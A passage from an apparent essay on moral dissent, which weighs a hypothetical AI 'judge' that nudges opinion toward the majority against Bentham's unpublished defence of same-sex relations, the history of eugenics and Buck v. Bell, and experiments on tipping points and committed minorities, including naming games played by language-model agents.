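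Disgust is unpleasant to feel, so a utilitarian has to count it as a harm, as Bentham admitted. Suppose that 100,000 men each gain one unit of happiness a year from same-sex relationships, and that eight million other people each lose a fiftieth of a unit a year from knowing about them. The disgust adds up to 160,000 units, so if a ban could remove it, a simple sum would favour the ban.

Bentham replied that the disgust rested on prejudice and would fade if people saw that the conduct was harmless. He also argued that if dislike were a good enough reason to punish, a majority could punish anyone. A Protestant who accepted that reason could not consistently condemn the Spanish for burning Moors or the Portuguese for burning Jews. He added that public hatred was already more than enough punishment for these men.

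The comparison with heresy is the most persuasive of these replies. It shows that a government that acted on such sums would do things Bentham's readers abhorred, though not that the sum is wrong in any single case. Bentham could have added that everyone is less safe under a government that punishes whoever is unpopular, which is a utilitarian reason to leave disgust out of the law. The reply about prejudice has a more practical weakness. As Sverdlik points out, the argument could not reduce anyone's disgust until somebody published it.

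### Why Bentham kept it private

In 1779 Bentham planned to enter a competition in Berne for the best penal code. He wrote to the organisers to ask whether entrants should state their views on "crimes of impurity" openly, and said he had written down his own but was not sure he should show them to anyone. His private notes show he feared people would accuse him of being homosexual himself. Schofield (2014), in *Gloomy terrors or the most intense pleasure?*, says Bentham believed publication would ruin his reputation. Sverdlik suggests Bentham may also have feared for his other legal reforms.

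These fears were reasonable. The New Republic describes crowds so violent that an acquitted man needed thirty or forty bodyguards to get away unhurt. Bentham still returned to the subject for fifty years, from notes in 1774 to a final summary in 1824. In the later manuscripts he replaced words such as "abomination" with neutral ones. He also began to discuss religion, arguing that the story of Sodom condemned gang rape and that Jesus had never condemned sex between men.

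Bentham came closest to publishing his defence of same-sex relations in 1823, when he issued the first volume of *Not Paul, but Jesus* under the name Gamaliel Smith but held back the material on sex. According to *Bentham and the Arts*, he seems to have hoped that William Beckford, a rich writer driven abroad by a scandal, would edit some of his work on the subject.

The manuscripts reached print slowly. The Spectator (1932) reviewed an edition by C. K. Ogden that included the tract "Offences against taste", which Bentham and his disciples had not dared to publish. A cataloguer commented in the 1930s that publishing some of the manuscripts would still lead to prosecution, according to The Conversation's *200 year old text sheds light on Uganda's homophobic bill*. Crompton's edition of the 1785 essay appeared in 1978, and the Bentham Project at University College London published the main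 later writings in 2013 and 2014.

### Wolfenden, Devlin and Hart

According to Sverdlik, courts hanged fifty men for sodomy between 1805 and 1832. The last executions took place in 1835. Politicians could hardly discuss the subject. *Homosexuality and the Law* (1958) reports that Robert Peel used Latin when he had to mention sodomy in Parliament in 1828. Parliament replaced the death penalty with imprisonment in 1861, and in 1885 it extended the law to any "gross indecency" between men.

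In 1954, after several widely reported trials, the government appointed a committee under John Wolfenden, a university vice-chancellor, to review the laws on homosexuality and prostitution. Its 1957 report recommended that private sex between consenting men over 21 should no longer be a crime, and only one member dissented. The committee held that the law should keep public order and protect people from injury and exploitation, and that some private morality was "not the law's business". Derry notes in *The Wolfenden Report, homosexuality and women* that people credit the report with bringing a new language and a new approach to the law of sexual offences.

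The committee made a more modest case than Bentham, who had argued that the conduct did no harm. It left open whether the conduct was immoral, which made its proposal acceptable to people who disapproved of homosexuality, including Church of England and Roman Catholic advisers who considered the acts sinful but did not want the state to punish them.

Patrick Devlin, a senior judge, attacked the principle in a lecture in 1959. He argued that a society consists partly of shared moral ideas and would fall apart without them, so it may use the law to protect them, just as it punishes treason. Legislators should identify the shared morality by asking what an ordinary juror would think. The law could forbid a practice if such people felt real disgust at it, not just dislike. But Devlin also thought the law should tolerate as much as society could safely bear, and he later supported the reform itself.

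The philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that Devlin had no evidence that private sexual conduct endangers society. A society may need some shared morality, but it can change its morality without ceasing to exist. Hart also argued that people cannot have a right to be protected from the distress of merely knowing that others do things they consider wrong, because everyone would then be free to do only what nobody minded. This argument is close to Bentham's point about antipathy. Devlin's most plausible claim is that people need some common rules to live together, but it does not follow that they need a rule against same-sex relations.

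The Sexual Offences Act of 1967 followed the committee's main recommendation in England and Wales, but it excluded the armed forces and the merchant navy. It changed the law more than it changed moral opinion. Many supporters in Parliament spoke of homosexuality as a misfortune, and the police went on prosecuting men for acts that did not count as private. Wider moral acceptance came later, after many more gay people began to live openly.

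### What the unread essay contributed

Bentham's essay probably contributed nothing to the 1967 Act. Someone on the committee could have read the tract in Ogden's edition, but there seems to be no evidence that it influenced the recommendation. The reformers later reached a similar verdict, much as Mill expected people to rediscover suppressed truths.

Bentham's published work may have had an indirect effect. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he mocked legislators who let their feelings decide punishments, summing up their rule as "punish as you hate", but he did not mention sex between men. Mill grew up on Bentham's ideas, Hart defended a version of Mill's position against Devlin, and Hart later helped edit Bentham's works. So Bentham helped supply the method that later reformers used, though they had to apply it to same-sex relations themselves.

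It is hard to say what would have happened if Bentham had published in 1785. A pamphlet might have saved some lives by giving judges and ministers doubts. It might equally have discredited him and made the subject even more dangerous to raise, because few people in Britain were able to listen to his view, even though it was correct.

France's new penal code of 1791 left out sodomy, along with blasphemy and other religious offences, because the legislators had adopted the general principle of punishing only real injuries to people or society. Hardly anyone had to defend sex between men in public for the law to change. This counts somewhat against premise 2 of the dampening argument, that correction depends on people voicing deviant verdicts.

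### Consistency as a source of dissent

Premise 4 of the dampening argument is that an AI judge's verdict leans towards majority opinion. Bentham's reasoning suggests how a judge could start from principles that most people accept and still disagree with the majority. Many of his contemporaries would have agreed that only a serious harm justifies a severe punishment, but they made an exception for sex between men, which Bentham refused to do.

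A judge can give every user the same answer and still apply its principles inconsistently, for example if it condemns sex between men for producing no children but excuses monks for having none. In 1785, a judge designed to apply its principles evenly across subjects would have told everyone who asked that the law against sex between men had no good basis. If people move towards the verdict they receive, as premise 5 says, it would have spread a view that almost nobody held. The judge would have had no reputation to lose, although the company running it would.

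In *Uncommon Sense*, Shanafelt (2021) argues that Bentham used intimacy between men as a test case for the full political and social inclusion of women and of colonised and enslaved people. The reasoning that a difference in taste does not justify punishment also applies to the oppression of these other groups.

Applying a principle consistently corrects a moral error only if the principle is sound and there is no good reason for the exception. Consistency alone doesn't determine which of two inconsistent rules should change, so someone who notices an inconsistency can remove it in the wrong direction. Bentham observed that English law punished sex between men but ignored sex between women. In 1921 the House of Commons voted to remove that difference by making sex between women a crime too, but the House of Lords blocked the change.

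Bentham's principle itself may be wrong or incomplete. Schofield reports that Bentham also defended infanticide by unmarried mothers, whom society would otherwise shun and drive into prostitution, and thought it kinder to kill a newborn than to let it live a life of suffering. Most people today would say he gave too little weight to the child's life. An AI judge that applied his principle everywhere would defend both same-sex relations and infanticide, and users who trusted it because it had been right about the first might accept its view of the second.

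Bentham's treatment of masturbation shows that a sound principle can give wrong answers when applied to false medical information. Using the same method that had led him to the right answer about sex between men, he called masturbation the most clearly harmful of all the practices he discussed, because "Physicians are all agreed about it". Sverdlik thinks he was probably relying on respected medical writers such as Samuel-Auguste Tissot. Bentham opposed punishing masturbation only because nobody could detect it, and he recommended discipline at home for the young.

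An AI judge would be in the same position whenever experts shared a mistake. It could expose an arbitrary exception in people's moral views using only what they already believed, but checking those beliefs for consistency would not have revealed that the doctors were wrong. Somebody had to doubt the doctors and examine the evidence again, and people are less likely to do that if the judge they all consult has repeated the error to them.

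## Eugenics: a reforming minority that prevailed and was wrong

Eugenics was a movement to improve the human population by controlling who had children. In 1900 its supporters were a small number of scientists, doctors and writers, and few other people thought they had a duty to the race to marry well. According to *Eugenics and Sterilization in the United States* (Stern, 2021), 32 American states had passed laws by 1937 that let institutions sterilise people they considered unfit. About 60,000 people were sterilised under these laws.

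Hardly anyone now defends eugenics. It is an awkward case for premise 6 of the dampening argument, that the good dissent a society loses outweighs the bad dissent it avoids, because society would have been better off if these dissenters had failed.

### From a London lecture to the law of Indiana

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. In a comment in Galton's *Eugenics* (1905), the physician C. W. Saleeby complained that the public knew Galton only for his work on fingerprints.

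In *Eugenics*, a lecture to London's Sociological Society, Galton (1904) proposed research on heredity, a register of "thriving" families, and social disapproval of unsuitable marriages. He wanted eugenics to enter the national conscience "like a new religion". He argued that nature improved living things blindly and ruthlessly, and that people had a duty to do the same work because they could do it quickly and kindly. He did not ask for sterilisation, and he warned that hasty action would discredit the science.

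Several people in the audience raised objections that critics were still using decades later. One doctor, Maudsley, pointed out that Shakespeare's brothers had the same parents as Shakespeare and did nothing remarkable. Another, Mercier, said the laws of heredity were so obscure that in practice they looked like chance. A third, Hutchison, thought better food for children would do more good. The novelist H. G. Wells suspected that the sons of judges owed their success to family connections, but he still thought the way to improve humanity was "the sterilization of failures".

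The social theorist Benjamin Kidd made the most far-sighted objection. Galton had once ranked the intellect of other races far below that of Europeans. Kidd said that by 1904 most people accepted that the data had been insufficient, and that it would have been awkward if anyone had acted on them. He feared that eugenics might revive old tyrannies in the name of science, and said a nation "cannot afford to make practical mistakes on a large scale".

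Indiana passed the first sterilisation law. Indiana Historical Bureau's *1907 Indiana Eugenics Law* (2007) describes how Harry Sharp, a prison doctor, began sterilising inmates in 1899, before any statute allowed it, and claimed about 500 operations by 1909. He and his superintendent lobbied for a bill that made sterilisation compulsory for certain criminals and mentally disabled people in state custody, and the governor signed it in March 1907. The next governor stopped the operations in 1909, and Indiana's supreme court struck the law down in 1921 because it denied people due process. In 1927 the state passed a new law that allowed appeals to the courts.

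### Carrie Buck

In January 1924 a Virginia court declared Carrie Buck, aged 17, "feeble-minded" and committed her to a state institution. She was pregnant, and said her foster parents' nephew had raped her. Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)* explains that her foster parents took the pregnancy as evidence that she was promiscuous and therefore feeble-minded. Two months later Virginia passed a sterilisation law. The institution's superintendent, Albert Priddy, chose Buck as a test case and had her guardian appeal, so that higher courts could approve the law before he used it widely.

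In 1917 George Mallory sued Priddy's institution for sterilising his wife. Mallory lost, but the case alarmed Priddy, and the new law provided for notice, a hearing and a right of appeal, mainly to protect the programme from the courts.

Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, was a former board member of the institution and a supporter of sterilisation, and he called no witnesses. Only two of the teachers, nurses and other local people who testified against her had ever met her. A social worker said that Buck's baby, Vivian, had a "not quite normal" look. Vivian later made her school's honour roll, and historians have found evidence that neither she nor Buck had any mental illness.

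The US Supreme Court upheld Buck's sterilization order eight to one in *Buck v. Bell*. Holmes (1927) wrote for the majority that a country that can ask its best citizens to die for it can ask a smaller sacrifice of those who "sap the strength of the State". He added that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes, and concluded, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." The comparison with vaccination fails because doctors had good evidence that vaccines prevented smallpox, but nobody in the case had properly tested whether Buck's supposed condition was hereditary.

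Justice Pierce Butler dissented without giving a reason. *Silent Protest* (Thompson, 2004) considers several possible reasons: Butler was the only Catholic on the court, he often defended individuals against the state, and as an experienced trial lawyer he may have noticed how feebly Whitehead had argued. Berns (1953) remarks that nobody knows whether Butler thought three generations "were not enough, or that the number of generations was immaterial". A written dissent might not have saved Buck, but it would have given later lawyers and judges an argument to build on. Chief Justice Taft had told Holmes beforehand that "some of the brethren" were troubled by the case, so other justices apparently had doubts but voted with the majority anyway.

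Before 1927, courts in New Jersey, Indiana and elsewhere had blocked sterilisation laws, while other states went ahead with theirs. The Supreme Court's ruling ended much of this disagreement by replacing many conflicting judgments with a single authoritative one, which was wrong. In the next ten years, seven states and Puerto Rico passed their first sterilisation laws, and other states rewrote theirs to match Virginia's. States had sterilised 8,515 people between 1907 and 1927. Encyclopedia Virginia gives almost 28,000 for the following decade, but Thompson gives just over 27,000 as the total since 1907, which would leave about 19,000 for the decade. On either count, the yearly rate at least quadrupled.

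### Reformers against custom

Eugenicists saw themselves as people of conscience challenging an unthinking custom. Many were Progressives, who hoped to improve American society through better laws. A Virginia newspaper praised the "progressive tendencies" of Holmes's opinion, and *Time* magazine called opponents of eugenics "sentimentalists".

Reformers in Britain used similar language. In 1931 the Labour MP A. G. Church asked the House of Commons for permission to introduce a bill for the voluntary sterilisation of "mental defectives", and admitted that it might be "in advance of public opinion". *Mental Defective* (Evening Post, 1931) names Wells and the Bishop of Birmingham among his supporters. *Sterilization of Defectives* (The Woman's Leader, 1931) also lists the Women's Co-operative Guild and the main successor to the women's suffrage societies.

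The eugenicists' case resembled the case against slavery in some ways. They asked people to give up a comfortable habit for the sake of children not yet born, who could not speak for themselves. Someone who judged moral movements by their tone, or by how much other good their members had done, could easily have taken eugenics for the next step after votes for women. But eugenics differed in substance, because its supporters relied on false beliefs about heredity and were willing to operate on people without their consent.

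### The case against eugenics

By the 1920s, opponents of eugenics were often the dissenters, at least among the educated. The best-known was the English writer G. K. Chesterton, whose *Eugenics and Other Evils* (1922) called eugenics a new morality, because people had always admired those who stayed loyal to a sick fiancée, and eugenicists now thought it cruel to marry her. He compared heredity to a soup that contains an unknown number of wines. Anyone can taste the wine, but nobody can separate it out again, and he thought it absurd to make laws on so little knowledge. He wrote that scientists had become the new state church, except that they used the law to enforce theories they might abandon the next day.

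The argument about ignorance was sound, and Holmes could have learned from it. But Chesterton's complaint about scientists and the law was too broad, since he also applied it to compulsory vaccination. He and Holmes both thought that vaccination and sterilisation had to be accepted or rejected together, and both were mistaken. Chesterton was also an unreliable guide on other moral questions. Cain notes in *G.K. Chesterton's essay "What Is Eugenics?" (1922)* that critics accused Chesterton of antisemitism.

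The Catholic Church's main statement, *Casti Connubii*, a letter from Pope Pius XI on marriage, followed in December 1930. It allowed advice to couples about the health of their future children but condemned compulsory sterilisation. It argued that public officials have no direct power over the bodies of people who have committed no crime. This objection would hold even if the eugenicists had been right about heredity. The letter also denied that people may choose sterilisation for themselves, and it called the equal rights of husband and wife "much exaggerated and distorted". Many people who now share the Pope's objection to compulsory sterilisation, including in Carrie Buck's case, think he was wrong about nearly everything else on the subject.

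Church's bill reached the Commons in July 1931. It required the consent of the patient, relatives, a government board and a magistrate, but Church told the House he regarded it as a first step towards compulsory sterilisation. Another Labour MP, a doctor named Morgan, replied that mental deficiency seemed to be increasing only because doctors had become better at finding it. He blamed much of it on poverty, bad food and bad midwifery. He also asked how people whom the law considered unable to reason could give valid consent, and why nobody proposed to sterilise the royal families that carried haemophilia.

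The House refused permission by 167 votes to 89. Reformers voted on both sides. Eleanor Rathbone and Ellen Wilkinson, two of Parliament's leading campaigners for women, voted for the bill, and the socialist George Lansbury voted against it. *Sterilization, Mental Defectives Bill*, a comment from that summer, blamed the defeat on MPs' fear of offending religious voters. If that is right, Britain avoided a sterilisation law partly because many voters held to an older morality that the reformers thought backward.

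### What ended the practice

Scientific criticism came early but had little immediate effect. Around 1930 the psychologists Henry Goddard and Carl Brigham withdrew their support for sterilisation, because inheritance had proved more complicated than they had thought and the intelligence tests less reliable. Goddard's study of a family he called the Kallikaks had been part of the evidence against Buck. Thompson reports that sterilisations still rose, from 200–600 a year in the 1920s to 2,000–4,000 a year in the 1930s. The criticism did not stop them partly because supporters found another justification. *Eugenics and Involuntary Sterilization* (2015) says that from the late 1930s supporters defended the operation as protecting vulnerable women from unwanted pregnancy, which made the science of heredity largely irrelevant.

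A more common explanation is that Nazi Germany discredited eugenics, but revulsion at the Nazis seems to have ended the popular movement well before it ended the sterilisations, which took place in institutions that few outsiders saw. The German law of 1933 drew on those of Indiana and California, and German courts approved at least 400,000 sterilisations. *Eugenics and Involuntary Sterilization* holds that the American programmes declined rapidly once these facts were known. This may be true of some states, but Indiana sterilised 1,231 people up to 1943 and 1,193 in the next twenty years. The Center for Genetics and Society says that the numbers rose in some states during the 1950s and 1960s, and Teaching American History's *The Progressive Era* notes that North Carolina's programme ran until 1977.

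States repealed their sterilisation laws in the 1970s, when Americans were paying much more attention to the rights of patients, women and minorities. In 1973 a lawsuit revealed that a federally funded clinic in Alabama had sterilised two Black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, aged 14 and 12, and the outcry led to federal rules on consent. Virginia and Indiana repealed their laws in 1974. The timing suggests that the principle of consent did more than the science to end these laws.

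That principle was already familiar to the people the laws affected. Stern's team is studying about 400 cases from California in which somebody refused consent. One mother, Sara Rosas Garcia, went to court in 1939 to save her daughter Andrea from sterilisation. But patients and their families had little power, and officials could ignore them. Virginia's governor apologised in 2002, nineteen years after Carrie Buck died. The Supreme Court has never overturned its decision in her case.

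### The dissenters that nobody lists

People who defend dissent usually mention abolitionists and suffragists but seldom Galton, although in 1904 he too was a reformer with few followers and an unfamiliar idea of duty. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that remain visible. Most people whose odd moral views were wrong and never caught on have been forgotten. Those who won and were later discredited, like the eugenicists, tend to appear in history books as part of the establishment that better reformers had to fight. Both effects make dissenters look more reliable than they are.

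Lists of famous dissenters also err in the opposite direction. They leave out dissenters who were right but remained unknown, so they omit some of the corrections that societies missed. Bentham's argument about same-sex relations would have been lost this way if his manuscripts had burned. Nobody can say how far the two errors cancel out.

There seems to be no reliable estimate of what share of dissenting moral positions later generations accept. A historian could try to make one by taking every moral demand in, say, a single year's pamphlets and following each to the present. But this would miss the views that people kept to themselves, and the historian would have to decide how to count positions, since the Pope's letter of 1930 could be one dissenting position or half a dozen. Later acceptance also does not show that a position was right, since a study done in 1930 would have counted eugenics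 among the successes.

### A thousand dissenting positions

An example with invented numbers shows what premise 6 depends on. Suppose 1,000 dissenting positions arise and 50 of them are right. An AI judge discourages 90% of the 950 wrong ones, which leaves 95, and half of the right ones, which leaves 25. Of the 120 positions that remain, about 21% are right, compared with 5% before. People would have more reason to take a dissenter seriously, but society would lose half of its possible corrections.

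Whether this is a gain depends first on what each kind of error costs. The judge has removed 855 wrong positions and 25 right ones. If an average wrong position does harm *h* and an average right one does good *b*, the society loses by having the judge only if

25*b* > 855*h*, or *b* > 34.2*h*.

So premise 6 would hold in this example only if a right position did more than 34 times as much good as a wrong one did harm.

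That threshold is so high because it is calculated as if every wrong position would prevail. In reality, most fail because people argue against them and parliaments and courts reject them. The table shows what happens if such checks stop half of the right positions and either 90% or 99% of the wrong ones.

| Later checks | Wrong positions that would have prevailed without the judge | Right positions that would have prevailed without the judge | Premise 6 holds if a right position does more good than a wrong one does harm by a factor of |
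|---|---|---|---|
| None | 855 | 25 | 34 |
| Stop 90% of wrong, 50% of right | 85.5 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| Stop 99% of wrong, 50% of right | 8.55 | 12.5 | 0.7 |

The second and third columns include only the positions that the judge removes. A society with good checks would reject most bad ideas anyway, so it has little to gain from a judge that discourages dissent, while a society with poor checks might gain a great deal. Britain had a check that worked on at least one occasion, in 1931. In the United States, the state courts were a partial check until the Supreme Court overruled them.

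The example generously assumes that the judge can tell right from wrong much better than chance. A judge that just discouraged unpopular views might remove 90% of both kinds. That would leave 95 wrong positions and 5 right ones, so dissenters would be no more reliable than before, and the society would have lost nine-tenths of its corrections. Mill's reply from fallibility is that nobody can reliably pick out the valuable dissenters in advance, which implies that any judge would be closer to this second kind.

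The judge's effect also depends on when people consult it. In 1904 a judge that followed prevailing opinion would have steered people away from Galton. By 1930 an American judge trained on newspapers, textbooks and the Supreme Court's opinions would probably have steered them away from his critics. Morgan and Chesterton, who helped check eugenics, both dissented from what many educated people believed. The table assumes that the checks stay equally strong after the judge arrives, but if they consist largely of people willing to disagree, the judge would weaken them too.

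Averages are also a poor guide when a few positions cause most of the good and most of the harm. The judge could remove hundreds of harmless eccentric views and still let through the one that leads to 60,000 forced sterilizations, or it could suppress the one that would have ended slavery a generation sooner. Neither mistake could be fully undone. Repealing Virginia's sterilization law could not give Carrie Buck the children she might have had, and emancipation came too late for everyone who had already died enslaved.

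## Experiments on how small minorities overturn a convention

Abolitionists and eugenicists both began as small minorities and eventually changed the law. Sociologists, physicists and economists have tried to work out how large a minority must be before everyone else follows it, a share they call the tipping point or critical mass. They study it with mathematical models and experiments that pay people to agree on something trivial. None of the studies below tests a moral view, but they show how a group can keep to a practice for a long time and then drop it quickly. They also allow a rough estimate of how an AI judge would affect this process.

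### Granovetter's crowd

Many decisions depend on how many other people have already made them. A worker is more willing to strike once most colleagues have walked out, because it is dangerous to be one of a few strikers. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At the threshold, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act even if no one else has.

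His example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join in. Two rioters are enough for the third, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join a single rioter and the riot would end there. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

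Moral dissent can work in the same way, since a person may privately think a practice wrong but wait for others to say so first. Suppose the person with a threshold of 1 asks an AI adviser whether to support a lone protester, and its answer makes her wait for one more. As a result, 98 others who would have spoken also stay silent. If the adviser had instead made the person with a threshold of 90 wait for one more, 90 people would already have spoken. Making the early joiners hesitate therefore does the most damage. Encouraging them has an equally large effect, because if one of the two people who now have a threshold of 2 became willing to act after one, the whole crowd would join.

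The example is deliberately fragile, since every step depends on exactly one person. In a crowd of 200 with two people at each threshold, delaying any one of them would change nothing. But an adviser that everyone consults would affect many people at once. Granovetter's equation for this is

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)],

where r(t) is the share of people acting at time t, and F gives the share whose thresholds are no higher than that. He applied it to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the thresholds vary little, hardly anyone acts. As they vary more, the number of people who end up acting rises slowly to about six. Once the standard deviation passes about 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100, because there are now enough people with low thresholds to set off the rest.

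With an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 15, the equation predicts that nearly everyone acts. If an adviser raised the average to 30, only about four people would act. The same increase would barely affect a group that was already far from tipping.

Luck also matters. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 gathering at random in a city whose people have the same evenly spread thresholds as his first crowd. In 37% of these crowds nobody has a threshold of 0, so no riot starts, and another 14% stop after one rioter. Two societies with the same mix of opinions can therefore have different histories, which is one more reason to doubt that the date of abolition was fixed in advance.

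### Naming a face

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested whether real groups tip. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same photograph of a face. In each round the computer paired people at random, and both typed a name for the person in the photograph. Each player earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they did not, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Players saw the name their partner had typed but did not know who the partner was or how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

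The researchers had also planted confederates in each group. Once the group had a convention, the confederates all began typing the same new name and kept to it until the end. The new name was an ordinary one, such as "Mary", that had often become the convention in earlier experiments. The ten groups were split into five trials, each with one group in which confederates made up less than 25% and another in which they made up 25% or more.

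In all five groups where the minority was below 25%, it failed. A few players tried the new name, but on average only 6% of the players who were not confederates were using it at the end. In all five groups where the minority was 25% or more, most players switched. Minorities of 25% to 27% won over between 72% and 100% of the other players, and a minority of 31% won over everyone. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group. In one trial, the minority that failed and the one that succeeded differed by a single person.

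Centola and colleagues had predicted a threshold of about 25% from a simple model in which each person remembers the last few names that other people used and chooses the most common one. Data from an earlier experiment suggested that people remember about 12 names, and with that figure the model correctly predicted about 80% of players' choices. In simulations of large groups, the model's tipping point was 24.2%.

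A minority this small can win because each person hears only a sample of the names the group is using. If a quarter of the names in use are new, a person has about a 1.4% chance that at least seven of the last twelve names they heard were the new one. Those few people switch, so everyone else hears the new name a little more often. If its share reaches a third, the chance rises to 6.6%. This process continues until everyone has switched if the minority is above the tipping point, and otherwise stops early.

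The share of dissenters needed to overturn a convention depends on how long people remember. It is much lower if they recall only the last few names and rises to about 40% if they recall the last 100. Conventions would be harder to overturn in a society that has a long memory or keeps reading old books.

The experiment gives good evidence that small groups playing this game have a tipping point. It gives weaker evidence about where that point lies, because it had only ten groups and none had a minority between 21% and 25%. Centola and colleagues wrote that they did not expect 25% to be a universal value.

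### Why an earlier model gave 10 per cent

Physicists had earlier arrived at a much lower figure. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, simulated a population in which everyone starts with opinion B except for a committed minority, which holds opinion A and never changes. The simulation repeats the following steps:

1. The computer picks a random speaker and a random listener.
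2. The speaker voices an opinion. People can hold both A and B, in which case the speaker picks one at random.
3. If the listener already holds that opinion, both of them drop any other opinion, unless they are committed.
4. If the listener does not hold it, the listener adds it.

When the committed minority was larger than about 10%, the whole population adopted its opinion quickly, even if the population was very large. With a smaller minority, the time needed grew exponentially with population size, so a large society would in practice never change.

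The two models differ mainly in how easily people change their minds. A person in Xie's model who hears A twice in a row gives up B, however often they heard B before. In Centola's model, the same person would still remember ten instances of B. Xie and colleagues limited their model to opinions that people could change without losing much, which excludes most of the moral questions in this history. A Quaker who turned against slavery in 1730 might have had to give up valuable property, his friends or his membership.

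Other changes to the rules move the threshold further. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) gives an example in which a single committed person among 327 overturned the convention when people influenced one another only imperfectly. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) let the committed minority move around the network and found that in many settings it always won eventually. The time it took varied, which matters a great deal in moral cases such as slavery.

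### When switching has a cost

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, designed a game that more closely resembles a harmful social norm. They ran it with 1,020 students in 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each period, the computer paired students at random, and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then the computer switched people's preferences, one person at a time, until everyone would have earned more from green. The students knew this was happening.

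Two partners who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was larger when more of the group had chosen the other colour. The first people to switch to green therefore paid the most. Let *b* be the gain from choosing the preferred colour and *p* the maximum penalty. If a share *q* of the group has switched, and the penalty grows in proportion to the number choosing the other colour, a person who chooses green expects to lose *p*(1 − *q*)², and one who stays with blue expects to lose *pq*². Green is the better choice when *b* exceeds the difference, which works out as

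*q* > 0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*.

The right-hand side is the tipping threshold. It is 30% if the gain is 40% of the maximum penalty, and 43% if the gain is 14%.

Some people will switch before the threshold because they expect to speed up the change. Andreoni and colleagues calculated that a group would have enough of these people if the threshold was below about 35%, and too few if it was higher. The prediction was right for 23 of the 24 groups that tested it:

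| Condition | Groups that changed |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Threshold of 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Threshold of 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves (average threshold 40%) | 1 of 6 |

The last row is the most troubling, because the students could have made switching easier by choosing low penalties but chose high ones. According to VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, those who still preferred blue set high penalties first. Others then did the same to avoid the losses of a transition, including some who wanted green. Almost everyone came to prefer green, but the penalties they had chosen prevented the change.

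The researchers also tried to help groups with a threshold of 43% change their convention. An opinion poll, held when most members were likely to prefer green, led to change in five of six groups. Telling people which colour most members of other groups had preferred at each stage worked in four of six. Rewarding the earliest supporters of the winning colour worked in three of six, and showing people each other's choices faster worked in one of six. Faster feedback seems to have discouraged the first people to switch by quickly showing them that they were alone.

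Most of the people who started a change would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. They tended to be more willing than the other students to take risks, and to dislike conformity more. This fits Zollman's view of exploration as a public good.

### How far the results apply to moral views

Özden (2024), in *Social tipping points are probably overrated*, lists newspapers, magazines and climate campaigners that have treated the 25% figure as a general law of social change. He partly blames Centola and his university for headlines such as "Tipping point for large-scale social change? Just 25 percent".

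Özden's main objection is that people are attached to eating meat or owning a car, but not to the name of a stranger in a photograph. He cites research that put the tipping point at 50% to 65% even for a fairly trivial choice, between reusable and disposable cups. His objection seems right, and it is stronger for moral views, because nobody in the naming game thought the name "Mary" was wicked, lost an income by using it, or faced expulsion as Benjamin Lay did.

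He also objects that the experiment paid people to agree, which he thinks does not happen in real life. This objection is less convincing, because people who agree with their neighbours receive invitations, customers and votes, and Andreoni's experiment was designed to represent such pressure. A better objection is that the players had no reason to care about anything except agreement. Someone who refuses to own slaves usually thinks slavery is wrong regardless of what the neighbours do, and a model in which everyone wants to match everyone else leaves that reason out.

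In 1969 the psychologist Serge Moscovici and his colleagues showed blue slides to groups of six, two of whom were confederates who called the slides green. When the confederates said green every time, the other participants said it in about 8% of their answers. When the confederates said it only some of the time, the figure was about 1%. Moscovici concluded that a minority has to be consistent to have any influence, and later models of committed minorities assume this consistency. But his minority made up a third of the group, a larger share than any of Centola's, and still did not come close to changing the majority's answer. The participants could see for themselves that the slides were blue, and they earned nothing by agreeing.

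Most moral questions probably fall between these two experiments. People have their own reasons for a moral view, but the reasons are less certain than the colour of a slide, and people also want to get on with their neighbours.

*The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025), a review of many studies, found average tipping points of 24% in models and 27% in empirical research, with values ranging from 10% to 43%. The averages are close to Centola's figure, but the review's quantitative results cover cases in which a minority view became the majority view, so they cannot show how often minorities of the same size fail. Everall and colleagues also accept that any general tipping point is hard to predict because so much depends on context.

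Changing what people do is also different from changing what they think. The naming game does not distinguish between the two, because players have no opinion about the face beyond the name they type. *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (Raineri, Ye and Zino, 2026) presents a model in which each person has both an action and an opinion, and can act against the opinion with some psychological discomfort. A person's next opinion is a weighted average of other people's opinions and that person's own latest action, so people who go along with a practice come to approve of it somewhat more. The model assumes this effect rather than demonstrating it, but the assumption resembles the reply Anderson could make, that beliefs follow institutions.

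### Groups of AI agents

Ashery and colleagues (2025) repeated the naming game with language models as the players. They found that groups of AI agents form shared conventions without anyone directing them, and that a committed minority can overturn these conventions. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes how, in such simulations, hard-to-foresee biases from pretraining grow into a larger bias when the agents interact.

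*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured thresholds for four openly available language models. In each round, two agents chose a word from a list, such as the names of emotions, and tried to match. Each agent's instructions included a record of its recent rounds. Committed agents always chose the same word.

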